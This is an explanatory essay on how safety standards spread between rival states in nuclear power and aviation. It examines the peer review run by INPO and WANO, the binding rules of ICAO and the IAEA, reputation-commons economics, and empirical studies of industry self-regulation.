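# How safety standards spread between rival states in nuclear power and civil aviation

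## The puzzle and the organisations involved

Nuclear power and civil aviation both depend on safety standards. A safety standard is a written or customary requirement for designing, operating or overseeing a hazardous technology, whether or not it is legally binding. Some standards are set out in treaties, while others are habits, such as a control-room operator repeating an instruction aloud before acting on it. Diffusion is the spread of a standard from one state or firm to others. Only a change in conduct counts as evidence of diffusion, so signing an agreement is not enough.

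Much of this spread has been between states that distrusted each other. In 1989, before the Cold War ended, companies that ran nuclear power plants met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). One of its first aims was for operating staff from every Soviet nuclear plant to visit plants in the West, and for Western staff to visit every Soviet plant. WANO achieved this within two years, according to *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, has 193 member countries, including both Russia and Ukraine.

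States that compete for power and markets have good reasons to withhold this kind of help. Knowledge of reactors has commercial and sometimes military value, and a competitor that learns to run its plants well becomes a stronger exporter. Yanliang Pan, in a history of US–China nuclear diplomacy, describes the prevailing American story as a race against Russia and China for nuclear technologies, markets and supply chains. Rivalry has stopped some cooperation. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a centre outside Beijing for nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material against theft and sabotage. Ten years later the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026), an American non-profit, reported that strategic competition had derailed official work on the subject, though experts from the two countries still met. But Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear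 Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that after the political opening of the 1970s China was "eager to learn" and the United States was eager to resume contacts that the revolution of 1949 had cut off. Hecker once directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, so this is a participant's view.

Rivalry alone, then, does not predict whether states will help each other with safety. This is partly because an accident in one country damages the industry's reputation everywhere, as operators learned from three reactor accidents.

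### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation got out. The unit was a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the world, so operators abroad had to ask whether their own crews would have done better.

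Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test at low power. The reactor's design made it unstable at low power, the crew had switched off several safety systems, and it had no full containment building. Fallout reached much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after instruments at a Swedish plant detected the fallout.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. A Japanese parliamentary commission later blamed the close ties between the operator and its regulator. Foreign governments could not attribute this accident to Soviet conditions, since Japan was rich, democratic and experienced in nuclear power. Within months, Germany had decided to close all its reactors.

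### What spreads, and how anyone can tell

Three things can spread: design rules, which specify what a reactor or aircraft must withstand; operating practice, which is what crews and maintenance staff do from day to day; and oversight, which is licensing, inspection and punishment. All three accidents involved more than one of these, but the main problem was operating practice at Three Mile Island, design at Chernobyl and oversight at Fukushima.

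They also spread differently. New training can change a crew's habits within months, but a reactor's design stays the same until somebody pays to modify it. Much of good operating practice, however, is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot get from written instructions. That is a reason to send Soviet operators to Western plants instead of sending them a manual. Oversight is the most political of the three because it affects a state's authority over its own industry.

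The organisations differ in whether they cover design, operation or oversight. For its first two decades, WANO reviewed how companies ran their plants, but not the plants' design or siting. Its members extended the reviews to design upgrades only after Fukushima. Design is what vendors sell and regulators approve, so operators probably had the least freedom to discuss it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, reviews oversight. Since 2006 it has sent teams to examine a country's regulatory structure when the government invites them. ICAO's rules cover all three areas in separate annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Annex 8 covers the airworthiness of aircraft, Annex 6 covers their operation, and Annex 19, in force since 2013, sets out what states must do to manage safety.

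Formal adoption of a safety standard is easy to observe but may not change what a state does. In ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, a "Standard" is a specification whose uniform application states recognise as necessary for the safety or regularity of international flight, and to which they will conform. A "Recommended Practice" is one they recognise as desirable and will try to conform to. Once the ICAO Council has adopted a Standard, it takes effect unless a majority of states disapproves, and each state must then either apply it or notify ICAO of the difference. A state can therefore legally depart from a Standard if it reports the departure. In practice, it can also fail to apply the Standard and report nothing. ICAO has over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and when its Council met in 2014 to discuss strategy, states still differed widely in how they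 carried them out. ICAO then started a campaign to help the states that had fallen behind.

Conduct is harder to observe. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how China manages dangerous technologies, told Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that funds the work, that industry associations are hard to research because they operate with very limited transparency. Accident records are at least partly public, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that a clean record over a short period proves little. A country with twenty reactors and no meltdown in ten years may have been careful, lucky or both. Researchers therefore have to rely on audits, counts of minor incidents and the testimony of people who worked inside the plants.

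### Who spreads standards, and what they can compel

**Industry associations.** An industry association's members are the firms that operate the technology. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) soon after Three Mile Island, and WANO took it as a model after Chernobyl. Both rely on peer review, in which practitioners from other organisations inspect a plant or regulator and make recommendations but impose no penalties. INPO can still press plants quite hard. If a plant is slow to act on a finding, the matter goes to a governing body that includes the chief executives of all the utilities. INPO also gives each plant one of four ratings, and the rating directly affects what the plant pays for insurance.

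WANO has weaker tools, because its members operate under dozens of legal systems. Every organisation that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it, but it is "not a regulatory body and has no direct association with governments", according to *Operators*, an IAEA guide to operators' networks. Its peer reviews began in 1991 as a voluntary pilot, and hosting them has since become an obligation of membership, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. When a plant ignores the recommendations, WANO sends follow-up visits, writes special reports and finally confronts the company's board, though it cannot close a reactor. Six days after the Fukushima accident, WANO circulated a report on it with the force of a recommendation, and within two months every other nuclear plant in the world had sent back a detailed answer. The answers are good evidence that plants paid attention, but they don't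 show whether each plant then changed its equipment or training.

**Professional societies.** Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and accident investigators have their own international bodies, such as the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). Their members are individuals or national associations of individuals, not the firms that employ them. These societies cannot compel anyone and have no vote on ICAO's standards, but they can contribute working knowledge while others are drafting a rule. IFATCA's *How ICAO works* describes ICAO as developing its standards together with member states and industry organisations. Observers from interested organisations sat with the technical divisions as early as 1945, when ICAO was still a provisional body. Today a new standard takes about two years. A group of specialists from states and industry drafts it,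 the Air Navigation Commission reviews it and sends it out for comment, and the Council, made up of 36 states, decides whether to adopt it.

**National regulators** can compel operators to act, but only within their own borders. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse a licence, fine a company or order a reactor to shut down, but it has no authority over a reactor in China or France. It does open its own work to foreign criticism. Its *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022), prepared jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), went to other governments for peer review at a meeting in Vienna in March 2023.

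Aviation regulators have a power that nuclear regulators mostly lack, because aircraft cross borders and reactors do not. A country can require foreign airlines to follow its rules in its airspace, and it can keep them out. This power belongs to individual countries rather than to ICAO, the UN aviation agency. In May 2021, Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk and took a journalist off it. ICAO called an urgent meeting but had no means of acting against Belarus, UN News' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* explained, while EU leaders announced plans to ban Belarusian airlines from their airspace and airports. Although that dispute was about an abduction, countries can also ban an airline for poor maintenance.

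**Intergovernmental bodies.** The IAEA and ICAO have states as members, and neither is a world regulator. IAEA safety standards have three layers: fundamentals (one objective and ten principles), requirements and guides. They bind member states only in projects that the agency assists, according to Tokai University's *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2024). States still use them elsewhere. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* records that the British regulator used them as a benchmark when it revised its own safety principles. In 1994 governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the IAEA calls the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. It commits states to report to one another but contains no sanctions.

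ICAO's standards have more legal force than the IAEA's, since a state must apply them or declare that it does not. But ICAO cannot close a country's airspace or ground an airline to enforce them. In a 2026 statement, ICAO repeated that judging safety in conflict zones is exclusively the responsibility of states, their air traffic services and their airlines.

### The expected weak link

Many analysts conclude that a country's safety depends mostly on its own institutions, because outside bodies can compel so little. They expect the worst accidents in states that are authoritarian, fast-growing or both.

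Ding doubts the conclusion but has laid out the reasoning behind it. Free media and civil society expose companies and officials who hide safety violations, and an authoritarian state lacks both. In an emerging economy, technology may also develop faster than regulation. The usual examples are Chernobyl and Bhopal, the Indian city where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. In their Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Drexel and Kelley attribute the harm at Chernobyl to a flawed design and operators' mistakes, and say authoritarian handling of the crisis made it worse. They apply the lesson to China's work on artificial intelligence.

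The argument also has an electoral version. In *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, McLean and Whang (2020) argue that governments enforce safety rules more firmly where citizens can easily remove them from office. They find that in countries under economic sanctions, the damage from industrial accidents rises in nondemocracies but not in democracies. This is better evidence than a list of famous disasters, though it covers industry in general and countries under unusual strain.

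The New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials have put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators cannot keep up with the pace of building. New plants are risky in any country because many incidents happen in the first months, while an organisation is switching from building the plant to running it. The World Nuclear Association points out that Three Mile Island 2 and Greifswald 5, in East Germany, were both almost new when accidents destroyed them. A country that builds quickly has many reactors and crews at this early stage at once.

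These reasons are sensible, but the famous cases support them less well than their frequent use suggests. Bhopal happened in a democracy with a free press, at a plant owned by an American company's subsidiary. Three Mile Island and Fukushima also happened in democracies, and three reactor accidents are far too few to rank political systems by.

The argument also leaves out foreign influences, since it considers only a country's own press, voters and regulatory staff. If foreign inspectors and colleagues can provide some of the scrutiny that a free press provides elsewhere, an authoritarian state could be safer than one would expect from its institutions. Ding began his research because China's safety record in nuclear power and aviation did not fit the argument's prediction.

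Safety standards can spread from one country to another by four routes. The first is peer pressure, in which operators compare themselves with one another and those that lag behind have to explain themselves to their colleagues. The second is binding rules, such as those in treaties and ICAO's annexes. The third is denial of market access, in which a regulator bars foreign airlines or manufacturers that fall short, so they lose customers abroad. The fourth is direct technical help, in which one country sends another experts, equipment or money. A government can justify a ban as protection for its own passengers. Direct help is harder to explain, because the helper bears the cost and a competitor gets the better plant.

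## Why an operator pays for a rival's safety

An operator can save money by paying to make a competitor's reactor safer, if an accident there would cost the operator money too. Researchers have built a theory of industry self-regulation on this possibility, starting from the premise that people outside an industry can see little of what happens inside it.

### Reputation as a common resource

Voters, passengers and insurers cannot watch a control-room crew at work. They know a plant is nuclear but not how safely it is run, so when one plant has an accident they think worse of all of them. The economist Jean Tirole formalised this reasoning in 1996 for members of an organisation. Outsiders observe each member's conduct imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by the group's past, and newcomers can suffer for what their predecessors did. Management scholars then applied the idea to the firms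 in an industry. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) describes such firms as sharing a "reputation commons".

An industry's reputation resembles a commons, a resource such as a fishing ground that many people use and none controls. Each fisherman keeps his whole catch but shares the damage from overfishing with everyone else, so he takes too much. A reputation, unlike a stock of fish, does not run out through use, but a firm that skimps on maintenance also keeps the whole saving while the rest of the industry bears part of the harm if something goes wrong.

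Governments add to the problem by punishing whole industries. The US government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the government suspended new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for every company, although everyone knew whose well had failed. A firm therefore cannot fully protect itself by proving that it is safe.

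People in these industries had noticed this on their own. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of American nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, Rees quotes the founding chairman of INPO, the American operators' association. The accident had shown the chairman that trouble at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In 2010 George Felgate, WANO's managing director, made the same point about plants worldwide. He said in World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety* that a chief executive who cares only about his own plants "will risk the investment of every other".

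Ding and Li (2026) build on this line of work to explain why rival states help each other. If a crash or a meltdown in one country damages firms everywhere, an international association has a strong reason to improve safety at the weakest operators, many of which are in emerging economies. The members share this interest, but it does not by itself give any one of them a reason to pay.

### A worked example

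In this invented example, an industry has 100 operators with one plant each. A safety measure costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of an accident at one plant by 0.001. An accident would cost the plant's owner $10 billion and each of the other 99 operators $0.2 billion.

The expected gain from the measure is the cut in risk multiplied by the loss avoided. For the owner, that is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. For each peer, it is 0.001 × $0.2 billion, or $0.2 million a year, and $19.8 million for all 99. The whole industry gains $29.8 million a year.

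The owner will not spend $20 million on the measure to gain $10 million, and no single peer will spend that much to gain $200,000. Yet the measure would leave the industry as a whole $9.8 million a year better off. The owner could pay $10 million and the peers could split the rest, each paying about $101,000 for a benefit of $200,000.

Each peer would gain even more if the others paid and it did not. The scheme can survive some free riding, but if fewer than 50 of the 99 peers contribute, each contributor's share of the cost exceeds its benefit. So an association has to settle who contributes before anyone knows which plant will need help, for instance by charging dues or requiring members to lend staff.

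The result depends heavily on what an accident does to the other firms:

| Effect of an accident on each peer | Owner's yearly gain from the measure | Yearly gain of the 99 peers | Industry total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loses $0.2 billion | $10 million | $19.8 million | $29.8 million |
| No effect | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Gains $0.05 billion in new business | $10 million | −$4.95 million | $5.05 million |

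If peers lose nothing, the operators have no reason to fund a $20 million measure, separately or together. The measure may still be well worth the money to people who live near the plant, whose losses the sum leaves out, which is the usual argument for regulation. If peers win customers from the accident, they have a reason to keep their know-how to themselves, because each would lose $50,000 a year in expected business by making the plant safer.

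However, the losses to peers need not be large. The $20 million measure pays for itself once an accident costs each peer about $101 million, roughly 1 per cent of what it costs the owner. If the industry had only ten operators, each of the nine peers would have to lose about $1.1 billion.

### Whether to admit the weakest firms

This arithmetic favours what Ding and Li call a reputation collective, an association that admits every firm, compares its members in private and sends help to the weak ones. They contrast it with a certification club, a voluntary scheme that admits only firms that meet its standard and rewards them with a public label. The club has to announce its results because a secret label is worthless, and it leaves weak firms outside in the hope that losing business will push them to improve.

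Barnett and King list the conditions under which outsiders can learn anything from a firm's membership in a club. Joining must cost bad firms more than they gain from it, good firms must profit from joining, and someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check the members. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms. That last condition is a problem in nuclear power, because a household cannot refuse the electricity from one particular reactor on the grid. Airline passengers can book with another airline, so clubs are likely to work better in aviation.

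Keeping the rankings secret is harder to defend, and Ding acknowledges that campaigns on issues such as sustainability rely on shaming companies in public. But he told Schmidt Sciences that a badly run plant may refuse to submit its data for ranking if the public will see the result, and will be more willing if only its peers will. Based on the industries he has studied, Ding thinks private shaming works better, though the secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check.

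After critics accused the European chlorine industry of being unsafe, its producers acted together to restore its reputation. Their association, Euro Chlor, first excluded weak members and then reversed course. In *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, Fauchart and Cowan (2014) use this case to argue that an industry's reputation is more and more often a "weak link" public good. Contributions to most public goods add up, so a large contribution can make up for a small one. With a weak-link good, the lowest contribution sets the level for everybody. If 99 plants deserve nine out of ten for safety and one deserves three, the industry's reputation is three, and it stays at three even if the 99 improve to ten.

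Expelling a company from Euro Chlor does not solve this, because anyone who reads about its leak will still see it as a chlorine company, and the remaining members will have lost their best means of influencing it. Expulsion makes more sense where the public knows the association's label and looks for it.

The pure weak-link model is probably too extreme for reactors, since a well-run plant can also have an accident. In the worked example, cutting the risk by 0.001 is worth the same at any plant. The better reason to start with the weakest plant is that it usually has the cheapest improvements left to make.

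### What accidents cost other firms

All of this assumes that one firm's accident hurts other firms. Researchers usually test that with share prices. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the market, and treat any further movement after the accident (the "abnormal return") as investors' guess at what the accident will cost the company.

Wimmer's 2011 talk, *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster*, summarises two 1983 studies of American utilities' share prices after Three Mile Island, one using daily prices and the other monthly prices. Both found abnormal losses, and the daily data showed the largest losses at firms with nuclear plants. The full study, *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* (2012), cites evidence that investors demanded a larger increase in the risk premium on bonds from utilities with reactors than on bonds from those without.

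Chernobyl is a harder test of Ding and Li's argument, because the reactor was Soviet and no American utility ran one of that design. Fields and Janjigian's 1989 study, described in the same review, followed American utilities for 20 days after the accident. All of them had abnormal losses, and the nuclear ones lost more. Since utilities without reactors fell too, something else may have been depressing the whole sector, so the gap between the two groups is the better measure of Chernobyl's effect. Even so, American investors marked down American companies because of an accident in a hostile state, as the argument requires.

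Fukushima had its largest effects in Japan. *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* examined Japanese utilities other than the plant's owner, none of which the accident had directly damaged, and found that shares in those with reactors fell more sharply than shares in those without. Results from further away are mixed. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* found abnormal returns for French and German nuclear utilities in the week of the accident, but only weak signs of a reaction in the United States. Basse Mama and Bassen (2013), in *Contagion effects in the electric utility industry following the Fukushima nuclear accident*, describe the fall among conventional European utilities as relatively small and short-lived. *U.S. housing prices and the Fukushima nuclear accident* found that home prices near American nuclear sites did not fall relative to prices elsewhere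 after the accident, which suggests that people living near reactors did not change their minds about them.

So "hostages" is, on average, too strong a word for operators in distant countries. But that average covers very different outcomes, since German operators lost their reactors to a political decision and American ones did not. Share prices over a few days also don't measure slow damage. When Barnett and King wrote in 2008, almost thirty years after Three Mile Island, American regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant.

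Some companies gain from a reactor accident. Basse Mama and Bassen found a lasting rise in the share prices of European utilities that generate power from alternative sources. But these utilities are outside the nuclear industry and do not belong to its associations. A reactor operator would have to win another operator's customers to profit from its accident, and after a meltdown those customers may not want nuclear power from anyone.

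**Air crashes.** Airlines differ because a frightened passenger can switch carriers. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, examined the share prices of American airlines after a competitor's crash. Airlines whose routes overlapped heavily with those of the crashed carrier did better than those with little overlap, which suggests that they were picking up its passengers. Airlines with little overlap tended to lose value, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. The first and third rows of the worked example can therefore both occur in the same industry after a crash, and direct competitors have the weakest motive to help, which is awkward for the theory. The finding also suggests that airlines should find it easiest to help carriers on the other side of the world, with which they share a reputation but few routes.

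A rival's product recall can hurt a company even where customers can switch. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

Barnett and King's own study of chemical accidents is the most thorough of these, because chemical plants have enough accidents to analyze statistically. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical firms between 1980 and 2000 and found 92 that injured someone and didn't coincide with other company news. They excluded the 1984 Bhopal disaster as too extreme. They then measured how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations changed over five days.

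After an accident, the firm responsible lost about 1 per cent of its value on average. Other firms in the same branch of the industry lost an average of about 0.3 per cent per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and 1989, and a negligible amount after 1989, when the industry launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care.

Bhopal thus seems to have changed how investors judged much smaller accidents. Managers felt the change too, and one insurance broker complained that the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything involving chemicals. But the "before" figure is shaky, because only about 4 per cent of the observations predate Bhopal. A loss of 1 per cent after a typical accident would also hardly justify a large safety programme. Barnett and King take no position on whether these small losses drove the industry to act, but they think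 firms feared a bigger accident, which seems right. In the worked example, too, nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding a rare and very expensive event.

### Safer plants or better publicity

Responsible Care is the best-studied case of an industry acting on a shared reputation, and its record casts doubt on whether such action improves safety. The American chemical manufacturers' association created the programme in 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent in ten years. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify what results to achieve. Firms assessed their own progress, the chief executive signed the assessment, and nobody from outside checked it. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

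King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They took the emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that factories report to the US government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory's total with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

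The second result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because that check relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. The cautious reading is that membership did not help. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

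A certification club fails when dirty firms join, because its label then means nothing. A reputation collective ought to take them in, as long as they then catch up, but the dirty chemical firms did not catch up on pollution. King and Lenox suggest this is because a chemical association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, without reducing pollution. A fishermen's union has to protect the fish themselves, because its members live off them.

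Barnett and King later found that once the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme existed, an accident at a member firm did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. The programme gave members no extra protection from accidents at other firms, so non-members benefited just as much. Barnett and King think openness may explain the reduced harm. Member firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. People who already know a plant and its dangers may draw fewer conclusions from an accident there. They did not measure this communication directly, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

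Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) used ten years of data on chemical firms to test two explanations of why firms paid for something that non-members got free. Firms might join for a benefit that only members receive, or to sustain an institution that helps everyone. The evidence favoured the second explanation. King and Lenox had also found that members tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals, which fits that explanation because such firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad name. In the worked example, a few peers may stand to lose so much more than $0.2 billion that they will pay more than their share.

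Pollution is also a poor stand-in for accidents, because a plant can leak a little every day and never explode. After Deepwater Horizon, a national commission proposed that offshore drillers copy Responsible Care, but nobody had yet tested whether the programme prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was the first test. It covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

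Members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other firms, but dangerous plants may be more likely to join. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that affects whether firms join the programme but not how many accidents they have. They used the share of a firm's toxic releases that the law already required it to cut. A firm with a high share gives up little by promising to pollute less, so it is more likely to join. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent.

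That number is probably too high. It implies that members' plants would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100, nearly four times the rate at non-members. According to the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants reduced the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be an improvement of perhaps 30 per cent.

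Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a programme would reduce accidents but not pollution because fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many accidents just by being more attentive. Chief executives had to sign their safety reports and face their counterparts at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting emissions takes expensive new equipment, and for many unregulated chemicals it earns the firm nothing. If they are right, peer pressure works where it adds to a motive that firms already have.

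The American branch of PIRG, a consumer campaign group, disputed that there was any improvement. PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at member companies' facilities from 1990 to 2003 and found no decline. However, it used a much looser definition of an accident, based on reports of oil and chemical discharges. Because it covered only members, it cannot show what would have happened without the programme.

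As a remedy, King and Lenox had proposed that informed outsiders check the members and penalise those that shirked. In 2005 the association made third-party certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result gives little support to the idea that an outside auditor was what the programme lacked.

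An auditor who can only withhold a certificate is also a much weaker threat than a regulator who can close a plant. King and Lenox cite INPO as a case where self-regulation seems to have worked, and they list the advantages it had over Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

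## Confidential peer review among reactor operators

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. In October 1979 it recommended that the industry set and police its own standards as well as obey the government's, and two months later the utilities founded INPO, the American operators' association. INPO has never had a regulator's powers, and the NRC, the government regulator, went on enforcing federal rules. INPO judged plants against what it called excellence, which often required more than the law did.

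Every company licensed to run an American power reactor joined INPO and remained a member, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The founders first considered filling the board with outsiders, but dropped the idea because the companies might not have accepted such a board's authority, according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). In 2007 the board consisted of twelve chief executives and two company presidents, while the outsiders sat on an advisory council. INPO therefore depends on the people it judges, but this has also proved to be its main source of power, because a chief executive who resists INPO is also resisting other chief executives.

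Dues from the utilities paid for most of INPO's $81.6 million budget in 2007. Some of its roughly 360 staff were on loan from the utilities for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 the utilities also lent more than 600 people for short visits to other plants. These visits are a good way to spread tacit knowledge, because the visitors learn how another crew works and take that back to their own plants.

### How an evaluation runs

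As of 2007, a team of 15 to 20 people visited each plant about every two years. The team was made up of INPO staff and senior reactor operators and specialists from other utilities. They studied the plant's data before the visit, then watched people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. They also watched control-room staff handle emergencies on a simulator and, if the timing allowed, observed a refuelling or a start-up.

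The team wrote up the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement". The company replied with specific corrective actions, which went into the final report, and INPO checked them at later visits. At a closing meeting, the team briefed the company's chief executive with the plant's managers in the room. It also passed on impressions it could not document, hoping the company would deal with a problem before it affected performance.

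INPO also gave the chief executive a grade for the plant. The practice grew out of a 1983 workshop at which INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators, including its overall judgement of the plant. By 2007 the grades ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin), and no plant had received a 5 for over a decade. The number of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed about the same, but INPO kept raising its standards, so the share of plants with good grades is a poor measure of progress.

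The chief executives meet privately once a year, and INPO's president shows them every company's grades by name. One chief executive described the meeting to Rees, the historian of American nuclear safety, in a passage that Taylor and Wolak reprint. The president praised the best performers first and worked down to the companies graded four and five, whose problems the group then discussed frankly. The executive said the experience "hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, also credited the involvement of chief executives for INPO's success, in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Both executives were describing a system they belonged to, and neither account shows how much the plants improved as a result.

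The chief executives see each other's grades but not the reports behind them. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these early reports and found them tactful, because the chief executives were worried that blunt language might hurt their companies. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later president of INPO, said the change made discussion more candid.

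The grades affect the utilities' insurance. Most of the utilities are covered by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, so one utility's losses fall partly on the others. Members have told INPO to let the insurer read their reports at INPO's office. Wallace, a former utility executive, notes in his slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2011) that the grade affects both the coverage and the premium.

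If a company still does not act, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. The last step is suspension from membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. INPO acquired this authority gradually. Some members challenged it during INPO's first five years, and Wallace records that senior executives reviewed it in response and made it stronger. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

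### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The usual example of escalation is Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's evaluators found that the plant's managers would not enforce standards and that headquarters gave little support for change. A year later, the evaluators again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but the next evaluation was still bad. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised the company's senior management so harshly that the board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved.

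Taylor and Wolak present this as proof that INPO could enforce its recommendations, but they leave out the regulator's role. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The top managers did not leave until 1988, when the plant had been closed for months and the company was paying for replacement power. INPO had correctly identified management as the problem, and its panel told the board whom to blame, but it is much less clear that the board would have acted while the plant was still running and earning money.

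Peer review did worse at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, where the evaluators seem to have missed the danger altogether. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity in it. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the water, at more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure.

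The corrosion had gone on for several years, so at INPO's usual pace at least one team would have visited during that time. The NRC did no better. It had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then agreed to wait until February 2002. The danger was not new, as INPO traces notable leaks of borated water at American plants back to the early 1980s. Staff at Davis-Besse had seen acid deposits and rust but had not found the source.

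INPO called the event a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers, examine its own attitude to safety and investigate any condition it could not readily explain. Its teams then checked each plant's response. In 2003 it also began separate visits to look for leaks and corrosion in the cooling systems of pressurised water reactors. INPO was thus good at spreading the lesson once one plant had learned it. But to find the hole beforehand, somebody would have had to look under the insulation on the lid, which a team that spends its visit watching people work may never do.

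### Why American plants improved

American reactors produced about 63 per cent of their maximum possible output in the early 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2007. A typical plant used to have six or seven automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose fell to about a seventh of its former level.

The figures don't show how much of the credit belongs to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined at once, so members can't be compared with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. Output is also a doubtful measure of safety, since Davis-Besse added to its output by running for an extra six weeks with a hole in its reactor lid.

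Unplanned outages are a better measure. *Learning by Accident?* (1996), by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, estimated how likely a plant was to have one at any moment, given that it had run without one until then. According to Taylor and Wolak's summary, this risk was already falling before Three Mile Island but fell faster afterwards, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest. One would expect this pattern from an association that concentrates on its weakest members. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and the worst plants had the most room to improve under any policy.

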